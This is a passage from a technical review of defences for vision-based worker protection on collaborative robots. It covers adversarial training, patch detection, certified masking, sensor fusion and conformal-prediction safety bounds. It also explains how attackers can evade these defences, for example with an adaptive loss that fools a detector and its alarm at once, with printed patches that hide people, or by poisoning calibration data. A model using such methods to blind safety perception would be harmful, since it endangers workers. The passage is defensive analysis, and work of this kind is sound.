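| 1 step | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 steps | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

The defence made this robot less safe in ordinary use. Each misread gesture switched it on or off without a command, and an unwanted start is much more dangerous than an unwanted stop. The study doesn't separate the two, but 7 of the 18 errors came in two scenarios where the robot should have stayed idle. If it began each scenario idle, at least four of those seven errors must have been unwanted starts, because it has to switch off before it can start again.

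Lechner and colleagues retrained only the last few layers of the network, which left the features underneath as vulnerable as before, so their experiment was not a fair test of what adversarial training can do. The version trained with 2 steps lost a lot of accuracy for almost no gain in robustness. It got 32.5% of attacked images right, whereas always answering "idle" would have scored about 45%.

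A second network on the same robot used readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser, to choose one of seven movement commands. For this network, the researchers replaced the small neighbourhood around each training example with a set of dangerous readings, such as all those with an obstacle less than 20 cm ahead. They used a method that calculates the range of possible outputs for each set, so the trained network provably never outputs "forward" for any reading in those sets. The ordinary network passed all seven test scenarios, while the three protected versions passed five, four and none as the rule became stricter. A failed scenario means only that the robot didn't manoeuvre correctly. For example, a robot stuck in a narrow hallway can't do its job but isn't necessarily dangerous.

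### Three kinds of error

Lechner and colleagues describe three patterns that such errors can follow:

- A *transient error* is a wrong answer to one input when the answers to all very similar inputs are right.
- A *conditional error* affects one kind of situation. The network is wrong there on average, and right on average elsewhere.
- A *systematic error* affects every input, like a scale that always shows 2 kg too much.

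The camera network's extra errors were transient and occurred in all the scenarios. The lidar networks made conditional errors, which occurred only while the robot was driving forward, close to the situations the safety rule covered. The researchers also offer a proof that their training tends to cause conditional errors, but the proof assumes that the network fits the ordinary data no better than the safety cases, and that assumption is very close to the conclusion.

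The distinction is still useful for a cobot because the next video frame can correct a transient error, while a conditional error lasts as long as the situation that causes it, as with the crouching worker.

### What later training methods changed

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested 456 models to see whether newer methods had solved the problem. They tried larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of small squares), and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights as well as the images during training. They concluded that the lost accuracy still outweighed the improvements by an order of magnitude.

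Their own gesture results look better than that. The attacks in this table changed pixels by up to 8 steps:

| Network | Training | Accuracy on new, ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, 8 steps | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| ViT-Large | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial, 8 steps, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

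The last network withstood most of the attacks, but it was 4.6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the standard ResNet50. Its error rate was 11.1% instead of 6.5%, which is about 70% more errors. A factory would have those extra errors every day, even if it was never attacked. The network also has about 13 times as many weights, so it needs more computing time.

The other two tasks support the pessimistic conclusion. In simulated driving, most networks with standard training completed all 200 runs in familiar conditions, but none trained against large attacks could drive safely. Adversarial training also made every model worse in autumn and at night, conditions missing from the training data. This is worrying for a cobot, which will encounter unfamiliar clothing and light far more often than an attacker. None of the certified lidar networks reached 80% accuracy, the level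 that appeared necessary in the earlier robot tests.

Training against tiny changes to every pixel also doesn't target patches. *PBCAT* (2025) describes adversarial training for detectors that targets physical attacks. It improved the detection of people by 29.7% against one adversarial texture. Stronger textures designed with knowledge of the defence broke every compared defence that didn't use adversarial training. But attackers can adapt to a hardened detector too. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between making new patches and retraining YOLOv10 on them. Each round of training helped, but newer patches still kept the detector below its normal performance.

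### An alarm for attacked images

A designer can leave the perception network unchanged and add a second program that flags suspicious images. Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, propose one for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They first measured the damage done by the fast gradient sign method, which reduced the average overlap between the predicted regions and the reference from 1.00 to 0.48 at ε = 0.02 and to 0.10 at ε = 0.10. Some classes vanished from the output, so in a robot cell the network could fail to label a person.

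They built their alarm from an image classifier already trained on general photographs, retraining only the last layer. That layer has 102 outputs, and they copied the weights of the first two to make a two-way alarm, without explaining why those should stand for "clean" and "attacked". The validation accuracies they list are all 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, as one would expect from about three images. They report no false-alarm rate or robot test, and they didn't try an attacker who knows about the alarm. The attack results are informative, but the study gives no real evidence that the alarm works.

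The missing test against an informed attacker is the most serious gap, because an alarm is just one more function of the image. An attacker who has its weights can lower two scores at once:

attack loss = score for "person" + λ · alarm score

The gradient of this sum shows how to change each pixel so that the detector misses the person and the alarm doesn't go off, with λ setting the balance between the two. If an alarm catches 99% of existing patches, it has done so only against people who weren't trying to avoid it. The iCub rejection rule and the ten methods that Carlini and Wagner broke failed against attacks designed to avoid them, and *DetectorGuard* (2021) reports that the first two defences against patches did too.

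### Finding the patch and removing it

A patch is easier to find than a faint change to the whole image, so many defences try to locate it and paint over it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences on 11 detectors with 94 types of patch. The scores below are average precision for detecting people, where 100 is perfect. The worst case is the combination of patch and detector on which the defence performed worst.

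| Defence | What it looks for | Mean score | Worst case | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | | |
| SAC | Regions resembling known patches | 60.9 | 20.6 | 44 ms |
| NutNet | Regions unlike normal images | 76.5 | 55.8 | 71 ms |
| PAD | Regions that don't fit their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 | About 30 s |

When the researchers designed attacks with the defences in mind, they easily got past SAC, but PAD resisted them well. They attribute this to PAD's large segmentation model, which makes it hard to calculate useful gradients. This doesn't show that PAD is secure, because the rule that fell from 75% to 3% under a better attack had also seemed robust when the first attack got stuck.

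In tests with printed patches photographed from 3 to 9 m away, PAD tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. For a robot cell, this is a worse problem than taking 30 seconds per image, because a system that protects workers can't use a defence that erases them. NAPGuard, which detects patches with a separate network, and LGS, which smooths areas of strong contrast, did much better in those tests.

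How well such a defence handles a new patch depends on the patches it was trained on. Retraining on the larger collection raised SAC's score against a type of patch it still hadn't seen from 4.2 to 71.3, but it raised the score of another defence, Adyolo, only from 18.3 to 22.4. A factory can't know in advance how much retraining will help against an attacker's patch.

### How masking gives a guarantee

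Certified defences avoid this arms race by proving that no patch within stated limits can succeed. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes certified detection, which guarantees a warning whenever a patch changes the answer, from certified recovery, which guarantees that the answer stays the same despite the patch.

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, developed a form of recovery for object detectors:

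1. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out first one side and then the other, which gives 120 masked images.
2. It runs an ordinary detector on the original image and on all the masked ones.
3. It drops each box from a masked image if a box from the original image covers more than 60% of it. It then merges the remaining boxes and adds them to the original ones.

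Suppose a patch hangs on a shelf to the left of a worker, and one of the lines passes between them. When the software blacks out everything to the left of that line, no pixel of the patch reaches the detector, so the attacker cannot influence that result. If the detector finds the worker in the visible part, step 3 can drop the box only in favour of another that covers at least 60% of it. If the worker fills a box of 20,000 pixels and the masked image gives a box of 10,000 pixels inside it, at least one box in the final output must cover 6,000 of those pixels, which is at least 30% of the worker's box.

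To certify an object in a test image, the researchers choose a patch size and check every possible position. If for each position there is a patch-free image with a good enough box, no patch of that size can hide the object. The table shows the share of objects that passed with the YOLOR detector and one square patch covering 1% of the image.

| Test images | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
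|---|---|---|---|
| VOC (everyday photographs) | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO (harder everyday photographs) | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

A 1% patch in the overhead-camera cell with the UR3 would be about 36 cm wide on the floor, or about 20 cm on a worker's shoulders, which are closer to the camera. A pattern on the worker is the hardest case, since the detector has to recognise the person from the part of the body that remains on one side of a line, perhaps only the legs. Results for workers might be better than these averages because workers fill more of the image. Almost half the objects in COCO are smaller than the patch, so it can cover them completely.

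The guarantee is limited because these figures include any overlap with the object, however small. A box around one foot would satisfy the certificate but could put the worker's nearest point in the wrong place. A system that stops for any person in view could use such a box, but one that measures separation would need a stricter certificate. The proof also covers only one patch. When two patches of 0.5% each could be on the objects, only 5.1% of the objects tested passed.

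ObjectSeeker lowered average precision on ordinary VOC images only from 94.3% to 92.9%. Its main drawback is that it is slow. Even with 10 lines in each direction instead of 30, one graphics card took 771 milliseconds per image, which would add 2.0 m to the protective separation distance in the earlier example. Eight cards and smaller images cut this to 40 milliseconds, with almost no loss of certified objects when the patch was far away. That is fast enough, but eight graphics cards are a lot of equipment for one small arm.

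In 2025, Zheng and colleagues still used ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard as their examples of certified defences for detectors. Against one type of real patch, ObjectSeeker scored 69 and 71 on two detectors, while NutNet, which is uncertified, scored 87 and 86. Certification against every patch of a given size therefore doesn't guarantee the best results against the patches people currently make.

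Much of the newer work on certified defences concerns networks that name what is in an image without locating it. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation its masks require but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) takes 4 to 155 milliseconds per image, depending on the number of masks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) can certify the names of several objects in one image, but a cobot also needs the person's location.

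Vision-language-action (VLA) models don't output bounding boxes that can be certified, so they need their own defences. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) report in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* that their defence reduced the task failures caused by adversarial patches in simulation. *CertVLA* (2026) proposes a certified defence.

### Checking the camera against another sensor

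A printed patch changes colours but hardly changes the wearer's shape. A lidar or depth camera still measures a solid object at the same distance, and an ultrasonic sensor still receives an echo. If the camera detects only empty floor where another sensor detects an unexpected object, the controller can slow the robot without determining which sensor is right.

The benefit of pairing a camera with a second sensor depends on the two failing for different reasons. Suppose each misses a person 1% of the time. If the misses are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also blinds the other sensor, such as a cabinet hiding the worker from both, they fail together about ten times as often. Each sensor also has its own gaps. A flat laser beam at ankle height can miss an outstretched arm above it, and soft clothing can absorb ultrasound.

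An attacker can mislead both sensors at once if the sensors share a cable, a computer or a network. Some depth cameras calculate distance by comparing two ordinary images, so an attacker who controls those images also controls the measured distance. If both sensors feed one neural network, it may learn to rely mainly on the camera.

A second sensor gives little protection if another vulnerable network interprets its readings. Lechner and colleagues' ordinary lidar network could be made to output "forward" when the readings showed a large object 10 cm ahead. A simple rule that stops the robot whenever a reading falls below 20 cm would have caught this error. The measured distance is a more useful cross-check than another network's interpretation of it.

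The rule for combining the sensors matters as much as the choice of sensors. If either sensor can stop the robot, an attacker has to fool both to endanger a worker, but the robot also makes every false stop that either one triggers. If both must agree before the robot stops, false stops become rare, but an attacker only has to hide the person from one sensor. Protecting workers from attack therefore requires the first rule, even though it means the camera can't save time by overruling the laser scanner when the obstacle is only a cart.

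### Plausibility checks

A program can also test whether a detection is physically plausible by checking that a person could stand at the reported position and that the size of the box fits the measured distance. If the camera's focal length is 600 pixels, a standing person 1.7 m tall and 3 m away should appear about 600 × 1.7 / 3 = 340 pixels high. A box 60 pixels high at that distance would correspond to an object 30 cm tall.

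That might be a false detection, or the head of a worker whose body is behind a trolley. A failed check should therefore never remove a detected person. It can safely reject a gripper location, because a mistake there only means a missed part.

Motion checks are more useful for noticing people the detector has missed. Someone who was in the middle of the cell can't have left it 0.04 seconds later. If the detector loses them, the program can treat them as still inside a circle around their last known position, growing at 1.6 m/s, until another sensor confirms that the space is empty. After half a second, the circle has a radius of 0.8 m. This works against a patch that someone uncovers inside the cell, but not against one that a worker is already wearing when they enter, because the program has no earlier position to start from.

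An attacker who knows the checks can also aim for a plausible error. The card picker's two-second rule checked motion, and the patch passed it by keeping the false position still.

### How the defences compare

| Defence | Attacks covered | Loss of ordinary accuracy | Added delay | Test on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Small pixel changes, and some patches if trained for them | From 93.5% to 51.8% with ResNet50 in the 2022 gesture test, but only to 88.9% with the much larger ViT-Large | None for the same network | Yes, a wheeled robot in ordinary use |
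| Certified lidar training | All readings in the forbidden set | From 84.7% to between 76.8% and 53.2% | None for the same network | Yes, the same robot |
| Alarm for attacked images | Fast gradient sign method | Unknown | Not reported | No |
| Patch removal | Patches similar to known ones | Varies, and PAD can erase people | 44 ms to about 30 s | No, only printed patches and a phone camera |
| Certified masking | One patch up to the tested size | 1.4 points of average precision on VOC | 40 ms with eight graphics cards, 771 ms with one | No |
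| Second sensor | Attacks that affect only the camera | None, but more false stops | Little if both run in parallel | Laser scanners already protect production cells |
| Plausibility checks | Sudden or physically impossible changes | None if a failed check only slows the robot | Up to a few frames | Yes, the card picker, where a patch got through |

A second sensor with a simple distance rule is the strongest of these defences for protecting people, largely because it doesn't depend on the network. The others are better suited to guidance or to reducing how often the distance rule is triggered.

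### Stopping whenever in doubt

Lowering an alarm's threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false stops. *DetectorGuard* raises an alarm when it detects a possible hidden object. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with YOLOR, it gave a false alarm on 5.2% of ordinary VOC images and 0.2% of KITTI images. At 25 images a second, even the 0.2% rate means one false alarm every 20 seconds on average. Waiting for five alarms in a row would remove many of these, but it would delay the reaction to a real attack, and false alarms can persist from frame to frame, as missed detections do.

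Stopping is nearly always the safe choice for people beside the arm. The main exception is when the arm has already clamped a hand and must release the pressure. But a rule that stops the robot whenever its perception is uncertain gives an attacker an easy way to halt production. An attacker needs a carefully designed patch to hide a worker, but may need only a life-size photograph of a person, a bright light or any garish pattern to trigger a false alarm.

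Frequent false stops tempt people to switch the alarm off. Letting the system dismiss some alarms, for example when the detected "person" is flat, would reduce these stops, but the system could then miss a worker who looks flat because they are carrying a large board in front of them. An attacker can also imitate whatever the system is set to ignore.

A better answer is to make the response to an alarm less disruptive. When an alarm sounds, the controller can switch from the camera to the laser scanner, or run the robot at a constant speed low enough for safe contact. In Bricher and Müller's screwing task, someone who triggered the alarm all day would then cut production by about 16% with the scanner or 35% at the constant speed, rather than stop it.

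## How can the risk be bounded when the model cannot be read?

An engineer can set a safety margin for a network without understanding how it works, by measuring its past errors and leaving room for errors of that size. The protective separation distance already contains such a margin, Z_d, for uncertainty about the person's position, but deciding how large it has to be is hard. S2DeMa assumed that its camera calibration errors followed a bell curve, but a network may make a few errors far larger than a bell curve would predict. Conformal prediction sets the margin from the measured errors without assuming they follow a particular distribution.

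### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses one part of the recorded data to train the network and another to measure its errors. Suppose a trained network estimates the position of a worker's wrist. An engineer runs it on 19 new images for which a motion-capture system recorded the true position, and sorts the errors, in centimetres:

1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 11, 19

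The engineer wants a sphere around each estimate that contains the wrist at least 90% of the time, so the accepted error rate α is 0.1. The radius is the k-th smallest error, where n is the number of calibration errors and

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 11 cm.

This works because the error from a new image, if that image was produced in the same way as the other 19, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 11 cm only if it is one of the two largest of the 20 errors, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. The argument doesn't involve the network's weights, so it also holds for an inaccurate network, which gets a larger sphere.

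A fixed radius is wider than necessary on easy images because it is calibrated on hard ones too. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a version that divides each error by the network's own estimate of its uncertainty before ranking the errors. If the resulting threshold is 4, a clearly visible wrist with an estimated uncertainty of 2 cm gets a radius of 8 cm, and a half-hidden wrist with an estimated uncertainty of 6 cm gets a radius of 24 cm. The network's estimates don't have to be right, because the calibration corrects them on average.

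Stricter targets need more data. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) notes that α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so 19 examples support a target of at most 95%, and a target of 99.99% needs at least 9,999. A system that checks for collisions 900,000 times an hour and may fail only once in a million hours would need nearly a trillion examples to meet that limit by this method alone.

The guarantee also requires that the new image could just as well have been one of the calibration images, a condition called exchangeability. This condition fails if the engineer calibrates in summer and the workers wear thick jackets in winter. According to *Robust Validation* (2020), a change in the inputs alone is enough to break it. Calibrating on thousands of consecutive video frames of one person doesn't satisfy the condition for a different person either.

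Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over all situations. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the sets always contain the truth for the larger group and never for the smaller one, they still contain it 90% of the time overall. In a robot cell, the smaller group could be every frame in which a worker crouches. An engineer who knows about crouching can calibrate separately for it, but can't do the same for a posture nobody has thought of.

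### From two cameras to 130 spheres

Thumm and colleagues (2026) built a protective system around this method. It works in five steps:

1. A pose estimator finds 13 joints of the body in the images from two cameras, and estimates the uncertainty of each position.
2. The software combines the two views to calculate where each joint is in space, and carries the uncertainties along.
3. A second network takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, and predicts the next ten, which cover 0.4 seconds.
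4. Conformal calibration puts a sphere around each predicted joint, meant to contain the real joint with a probability of 99.99%. With 13 joints and ten time steps, each prediction has 130 spheres.
5. The software joins neighbouring spheres into capsules, adds the thickness of the body part, and passes the result to a program that decides whether the robot may move.

Between two steps, the spheres grow at 2 m/s, a speed taken from ISO 13855, the standard on how fast people approach machines.

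### A shield that always keeps a way to stop

The program in the last step is SARA shield, which Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) describe in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. In every control cycle, the shield plans the robot's next small movement, followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. It then calculates all the space the robot could occupy before it stops, and all the space the person's body could reach in the same time. If the two don't overlap, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise, it brakes along the last path that passed the check.

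The robot starts from a standstill and makes each movement only if a checked way to stop follows it, so it should always be able to stop safely. This assumes that the error and delay in measuring the person stay within known bounds, that nobody moves faster than the assumed speed, and that the robot follows its planned path closely enough. An engineer can check the shield's logic like that of any other program, because the networks affect it only through the capsules.

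The 2024 version also permits contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below an injury threshold for the body part it might hit. The thresholds are stricter where the robot could clamp someone, since a person who isn't clamped can tolerate up to 20 times as much force. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) used these thresholds to check a deployed manufacturing robot. The robot's peak energy was 0.295 J, below the 0.49 J limit for an unclamped hand. The 2026 vision-based system allows no contact until the robot has stopped.

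### Where 9.5 × 10^-7 comes from

Thumm and colleagues report a PFH_D of at most 9.5 × 10^-7, just inside the range for PL d. They get it by multiplying three numbers:

PFH_D ≤ N × P(F) × P(D | F)

N is the number of checks in an hour. One check every 4 milliseconds makes 900,000.

P(F) is the probability that a prediction fails, meaning that a joint is outside its sphere at one or more of the ten time steps. The reported value is 0.013. This is much higher than the target of 1 in 10,000 for a single sphere because a prediction has 130 spheres and fails if any of them misses its joint.

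P(D | F) is the probability that a failed prediction leads to a dangerous failure, meaning contact with the person on a path that the shield had approved. Most failed predictions are harmless because the person is nowhere near the arm. To find out how many are dangerous, the researchers placed the failed predictions at random positions and angles around a simulated robot that followed a recorded pick-and-place path. In 2.65 × 10^11 trials, the robot hit the person 4 times.

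Dividing 4 by 2.65 × 10^11 gives 1.5 × 10^-11, but with so few collisions the true rate could easily be higher. The researchers wanted 99.999% confidence in the final result. At that level, the upper limit corresponds to about 21.5 collisions instead of 4, and 21.5 / (2.65 × 10^11) is about 8.1 × 10^-11. The product is

900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10^-11 ≈ 9.5 × 10^-7

The result is barely within PL d. With five collisions instead of four, the same formula gives about 1.03 × 10^-6, which is outside that range. More simulated placements could easily tighten the last factor, but the 0.013 is harder to improve because it depends on recordings of real people.

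Thumm and colleagues allowed for the similarity of consecutive frames, which many evaluations ignore. Neighbouring predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses, so they calculated the limit on P(F) as if they had far fewer predictions. This correction accounts for a crouching worker in the recordings, but not for postures the recordings don't contain.

Their definition of a dangerous failure is more of a problem. ISO 13849-1 counts dangerous failures even when nobody is nearby. Thumm and colleagues count only collisions, and in their simulation the person is in the robot's path for just 2.3 minutes an hour. The risk assessment already accounts for how often people face the hazard when it sets the required performance level, so their figure counts low exposure twice. If a worker spent 23 minutes an hour in the robot's path, the result would probably be about ten times as high.

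Counting every failed prediction as dangerous gives as many as 11,700 dangerous failures an hour, which is far too pessimistic because it includes joints that stray slightly outside a sphere on the other side of the room. A rate in the standard's sense would have to count only the failures that would have let the robot hit someone within reach.

### How much space does calibration save?

The researchers compared four ways of drawing the spheres. The table converts their reported volumes into radii, because the distance a robot must keep depends on the radius.

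| Method | Share of joints outside their spheres | Median radius | Radius that 5% of spheres exceed | Simulated collisions | PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere grows at 2 m/s (ISO 13855) | 5.0 × 10^-6 | 55 cm | 92 cm | 0 | 1.62 × 10^-7 |
| Conformal, one threshold for the whole prediction | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 46 cm | 115 cm | 0 | 1.91 × 10^-8 |
| Conformal, one threshold per joint and step | 1.6 × 10^-4 | 28 cm | 54 cm | 4 | 9.5 × 10^-7 |
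| No conformal calibration | 6.8 × 10^-3 | 14 cm | 35 cm | 24,722 | 1.61 × 10^-2 |

The main version's spheres have a 7.6 times smaller median volume than those in the first row. That sounds like more than it is, since the radius only halves, but 27 cm is still worth having in a cell where people and robot work about a metre apart. The first row relies on learned vision too. It starts from a calibrated sphere around the last estimated pose and lets it grow at the maximum speed, so it replaces the motion prediction but not the pose estimator. (With no collisions, the formula gives about 1.2 × 10^-7 for this row, not 1.62 × 10^-7. Either value is within PL d.)

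The last row is the best argument for calibrating. It uses the networks' own uncertainty estimates as if the errors were normally distributed, and the bound rises to one collision every 62 hours.

The version with a single threshold looks better for protecting people, although Thumm and colleagues treat it as a side experiment. It ranks the largest scaled error in each whole prediction, so all 130 spheres are meant to hold at once. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) calibrates the predicted path of a vehicle with a trailer in the same way. The single threshold gives a PFH_D about 50 times lower than the headline figure, and its median radius is still smaller than with the 2 m/s rule. However, its largest spheres are more than a metre in radius, so the robot would have to stop more often when the person is hard to predict.

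### One person for calibration, another for testing

Thumm and colleagues used Human3.6M, a public motion-capture dataset. They trained on five people, calibrated on half the recordings of a sixth, and tested on a seventh. The dataset has many frames, but each person counts as only one example when judging whether the system will work for a new worker. With one person for calibration, a new person is as likely as not to be harder to predict than that person. By the ranking argument, 99.99% confidence that the next worker is no harder to predict than the hardest person in the calibration data would require calibrating on 9,999 people.

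The test shows a small effect of this kind. The spheres should have missed at most 1 joint in 10,000 but missed 1.6 in 10,000, and the change of person is a likely reason. The researchers also removed all movements faster than 2 m/s from the test data, since the ISO model assumes that nobody moves faster, so the result doesn't cover a worker who snatches a falling part.

The system assumes that exactly one person is always in view. If it detects nobody, it treats the image as unfamiliar rather than as an empty cell, which is the safer assumption. It can then continue with its earlier predictions for at most ten frames, after which the shield has no valid capsules to check against. A robot with this system therefore couldn't work while the person is on a break, and a second worker would have no spheres. Thumm and colleagues leave the handling of people who come and go to future work.

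They also tested the system on a real Franka robot, which stopped every time before the operator could reach it, but they don't report how many tests they ran. The test cell had one depth camera instead of two ordinary ones, so the PFH_D calculated from the dataset doesn't apply to it.

### The monitor that missed 434 failures

The calibrated spheres can't be relied on when an input is unlike the calibration data, so the system has one monitor that checks the camera image for out-of-distribution inputs and another that checks the sequence of poses. Both use the score from *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024), which roughly measures how strongly the output for an input depends on combinations of weights that the training data left undetermined. The score works on an already trained network and needs little memory. Thumm and colleagues set the alarm thresholds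 so that about 10% of the calibration inputs exceed them.

When the image monitor raises an alarm, the system replaces the current pose with the one it had predicted for that moment. Motion prediction needs 50 poses, so without this replacement a single bad frame would spoil it for two seconds. To avoid relying only on its own predictions, the system accepts a new prediction only if the last three poses came from images. Compared with requiring 50 good images in a row, this reduced the share of time without valid input from 16.6% to 12.6%, and the average position error rose by only 1.9%.

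Those percentages are further evidence that errors cluster. Thumm and colleagues calculate that if the monitor rejected 5% of frames independently, 92.3% of 50-frame sequences would contain a rejected frame. The measured share was far lower, as expected if rejected frames mostly come in groups.

The monitors did well in tests with obviously wrong inputs. The image monitor distinguished the dataset's images from pictures of tigers almost perfectly, and the motion monitor recognised poses in shuffled order nearly as well. But in the main test, filtering out the flagged inputs removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions. Rejecting 10% of inputs at random would have removed about 44.

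Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, explain how this can happen. A monitor of this type looks for unfamiliar inputs, but a safety engineer wants to find wrong outputs, and the two only partly overlap. A network can be wrong about an image that closely resembles its training data and right about an unfamiliar one. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of test photographs, a classifier still named 80% of them correctly, so a monitor that rejected them all would have caused many needless stops. They recommend judging monitors by the share of wrong outputs they catch, and by that measure the monitors in Thumm and colleagues' system did almost nothing. A fair test on pictures closer to a robot cell, such as workers in welding masks, might show some benefit.

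The monitors are also slow. On a powerful graphics card, the whole calculation took a median of 65.86 milliseconds, 45 of them for the two monitors. A new image arrives every 40 milliseconds. The system could keep up by processing several images at once, but each result would still be about 66 milliseconds old, and a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 13 cm in that time. A protective system also has to be designed for the longest delay, which is greater than the median. Thumm and colleagues list real-time guarantees as future work.

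The system has a single channel, so one fault in a camera or computer can disable it. The researchers acknowledge that it therefore can't meet category 3 on its own, whatever its PFH_D.

### Why the guarantee fails under attack

An attacker breaks conformal prediction's assumption that a new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. In the wrist example, that assumption is why a new error had a 10% chance of exceeding 11 cm. If someone searches for the pattern that produces the largest error, the error can reach half a metre while the radius stays at 11 cm. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), which deals with computer networks, states formally that the share of cases in which the set contains the truth can fall to zero.

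Scaling the spheres by the network's own uncertainty estimate also lets an attacker change their size. A pattern that shifts the estimated position and lowers the estimated uncertainty would produce a small sphere in the wrong place, while one that raises the uncertainty would enlarge the spheres until the robot stops.

Attackers can also poison the calibration data, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists this among the method's weaknesses. If someone deletes the two largest errors from the wrist example, the radius shrinks from 11 cm to 8 cm.

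The monitors are unlikely to help much. According to *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), attacks such as projected gradient descent are hard for this type of monitor to recognise. In Thumm and colleagues' system, the image monitor checks only the first of the two cameras, so a device in the second camera's cable could alter that camera's image without the image monitor detecting it. The motion monitor might still detect an odd sequence of poses. Thumm and colleagues report no tests with an attacker.

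### Can calibration allow for an attacker?

Several groups have tried to restore the guarantee by making the prediction sets larger. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) uses software that calculates the range of outputs a network can produce when an attacker changes each input value by up to ε. It then ranks the worst possible errors instead of the measured ones. The original guarantee holds again if the attacker stays within ε.

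They tested this on simulated agents, using a network that predicts a range for the total reward. The ranges were meant to contain the true value in 90% of cases. In one task, the ordinary method's ranges did so in only 74.5% of cases under attack. The attack was the single-step fast gradient sign method, and a stronger one might have lowered that figure further. The protected version reached 96.6%, but its ranges were 64% longer. If a sphere's radius grew by the same proportion, 28 cm would become 46 cm, about the size of the spheres with a single threshold.

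That would be acceptable, but the method isn't ready for a system like Thumm and colleagues'. The calculation works for small and medium-sized networks, but for large ones it is either too slow or too imprecise to be useful. It also doesn't cover printed patches. An older approach, which averages the output over many noisy copies of the image, did worse. In the image tests, one version put every possible class into the set, which for a robot would be equivalent to a sphere that fills the room.

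*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) gives a way to calculate how far the reliability of the existing prediction sets could fall under an attack of a given size, without changing the sets. An engineer could then at least judge how far to trust the PFH_D calculation if someone tampers with the images. The method is efficient only for networks whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes.

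Calibrating on attacked images is simpler. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, did this with image classifiers and kept coverage within two percentage points of the 90% target, but only for attacks of roughly the strength they had assumed. A weaker attack leaves the prediction sets needlessly large, and a stronger one breaks the guarantee. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a similar drawback in a task with four possible answers. Calibrating on attacked examples restored 90% coverage, but the system then acted without human help on only 3.6% of the items, compared with 44.6% before. The method also required knowing in advance which items the attacker would target.

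The shield in Thumm and colleagues' 2024 framework can take the person's position from a laser scanner instead of cameras and assume that the person could move at maximum speed in any direction. The robot would then keep a greater distance and lose much of the time that the cameras save, but a printed pattern in front of a camera could no longer influence which paths the shield approves.

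## What must be shown before learned vision may protect workers?

Assessors know how to test a laser scanner, so a shield that relies on one can go into a factory with less dispute than a shield that relies on a camera and a trained network, even if the camera system's calculated PFH_D is within PL d. The assessment also covers far more than the sensor. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), an interview study of companies, describes a manufacturer that used collaborative arms almost exclusively but kept all of them behind Plexiglas because the parts they handled had sharp edges. Many of the companies were unsure how to define safety standards for robots without cages.

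### Assessing a welding cell

Gleirscher and colleagues' *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* works through an example. A robot stands between a spot-welding machine and an area where it hands parts over to an operator. The operator normally sits outside the cell, but its sides are open and staff can walk in. The arm could hit someone, and welding sparks could burn them. For each situation that could lead to such an accident, the assessors specify a response and a condition for restarting:

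| Situation | Response | Normal work resumes when |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot use the hand-over area at the same time | Safety-rated monitored stop | The operator has left the area |
| Operator approaches the area while the robot is bringing a part | Power and force limiting | The operator has left the area |
| Someone enters the cell while the robot is moving or welding is under way | Welding stops, and the robot switches to speed and separation monitoring | The person has left and acknowledged a safety notice |
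| Someone is close to the welding point during work | Welding stops, and the robot makes a monitored stop | The person has left and acknowledged the notice |

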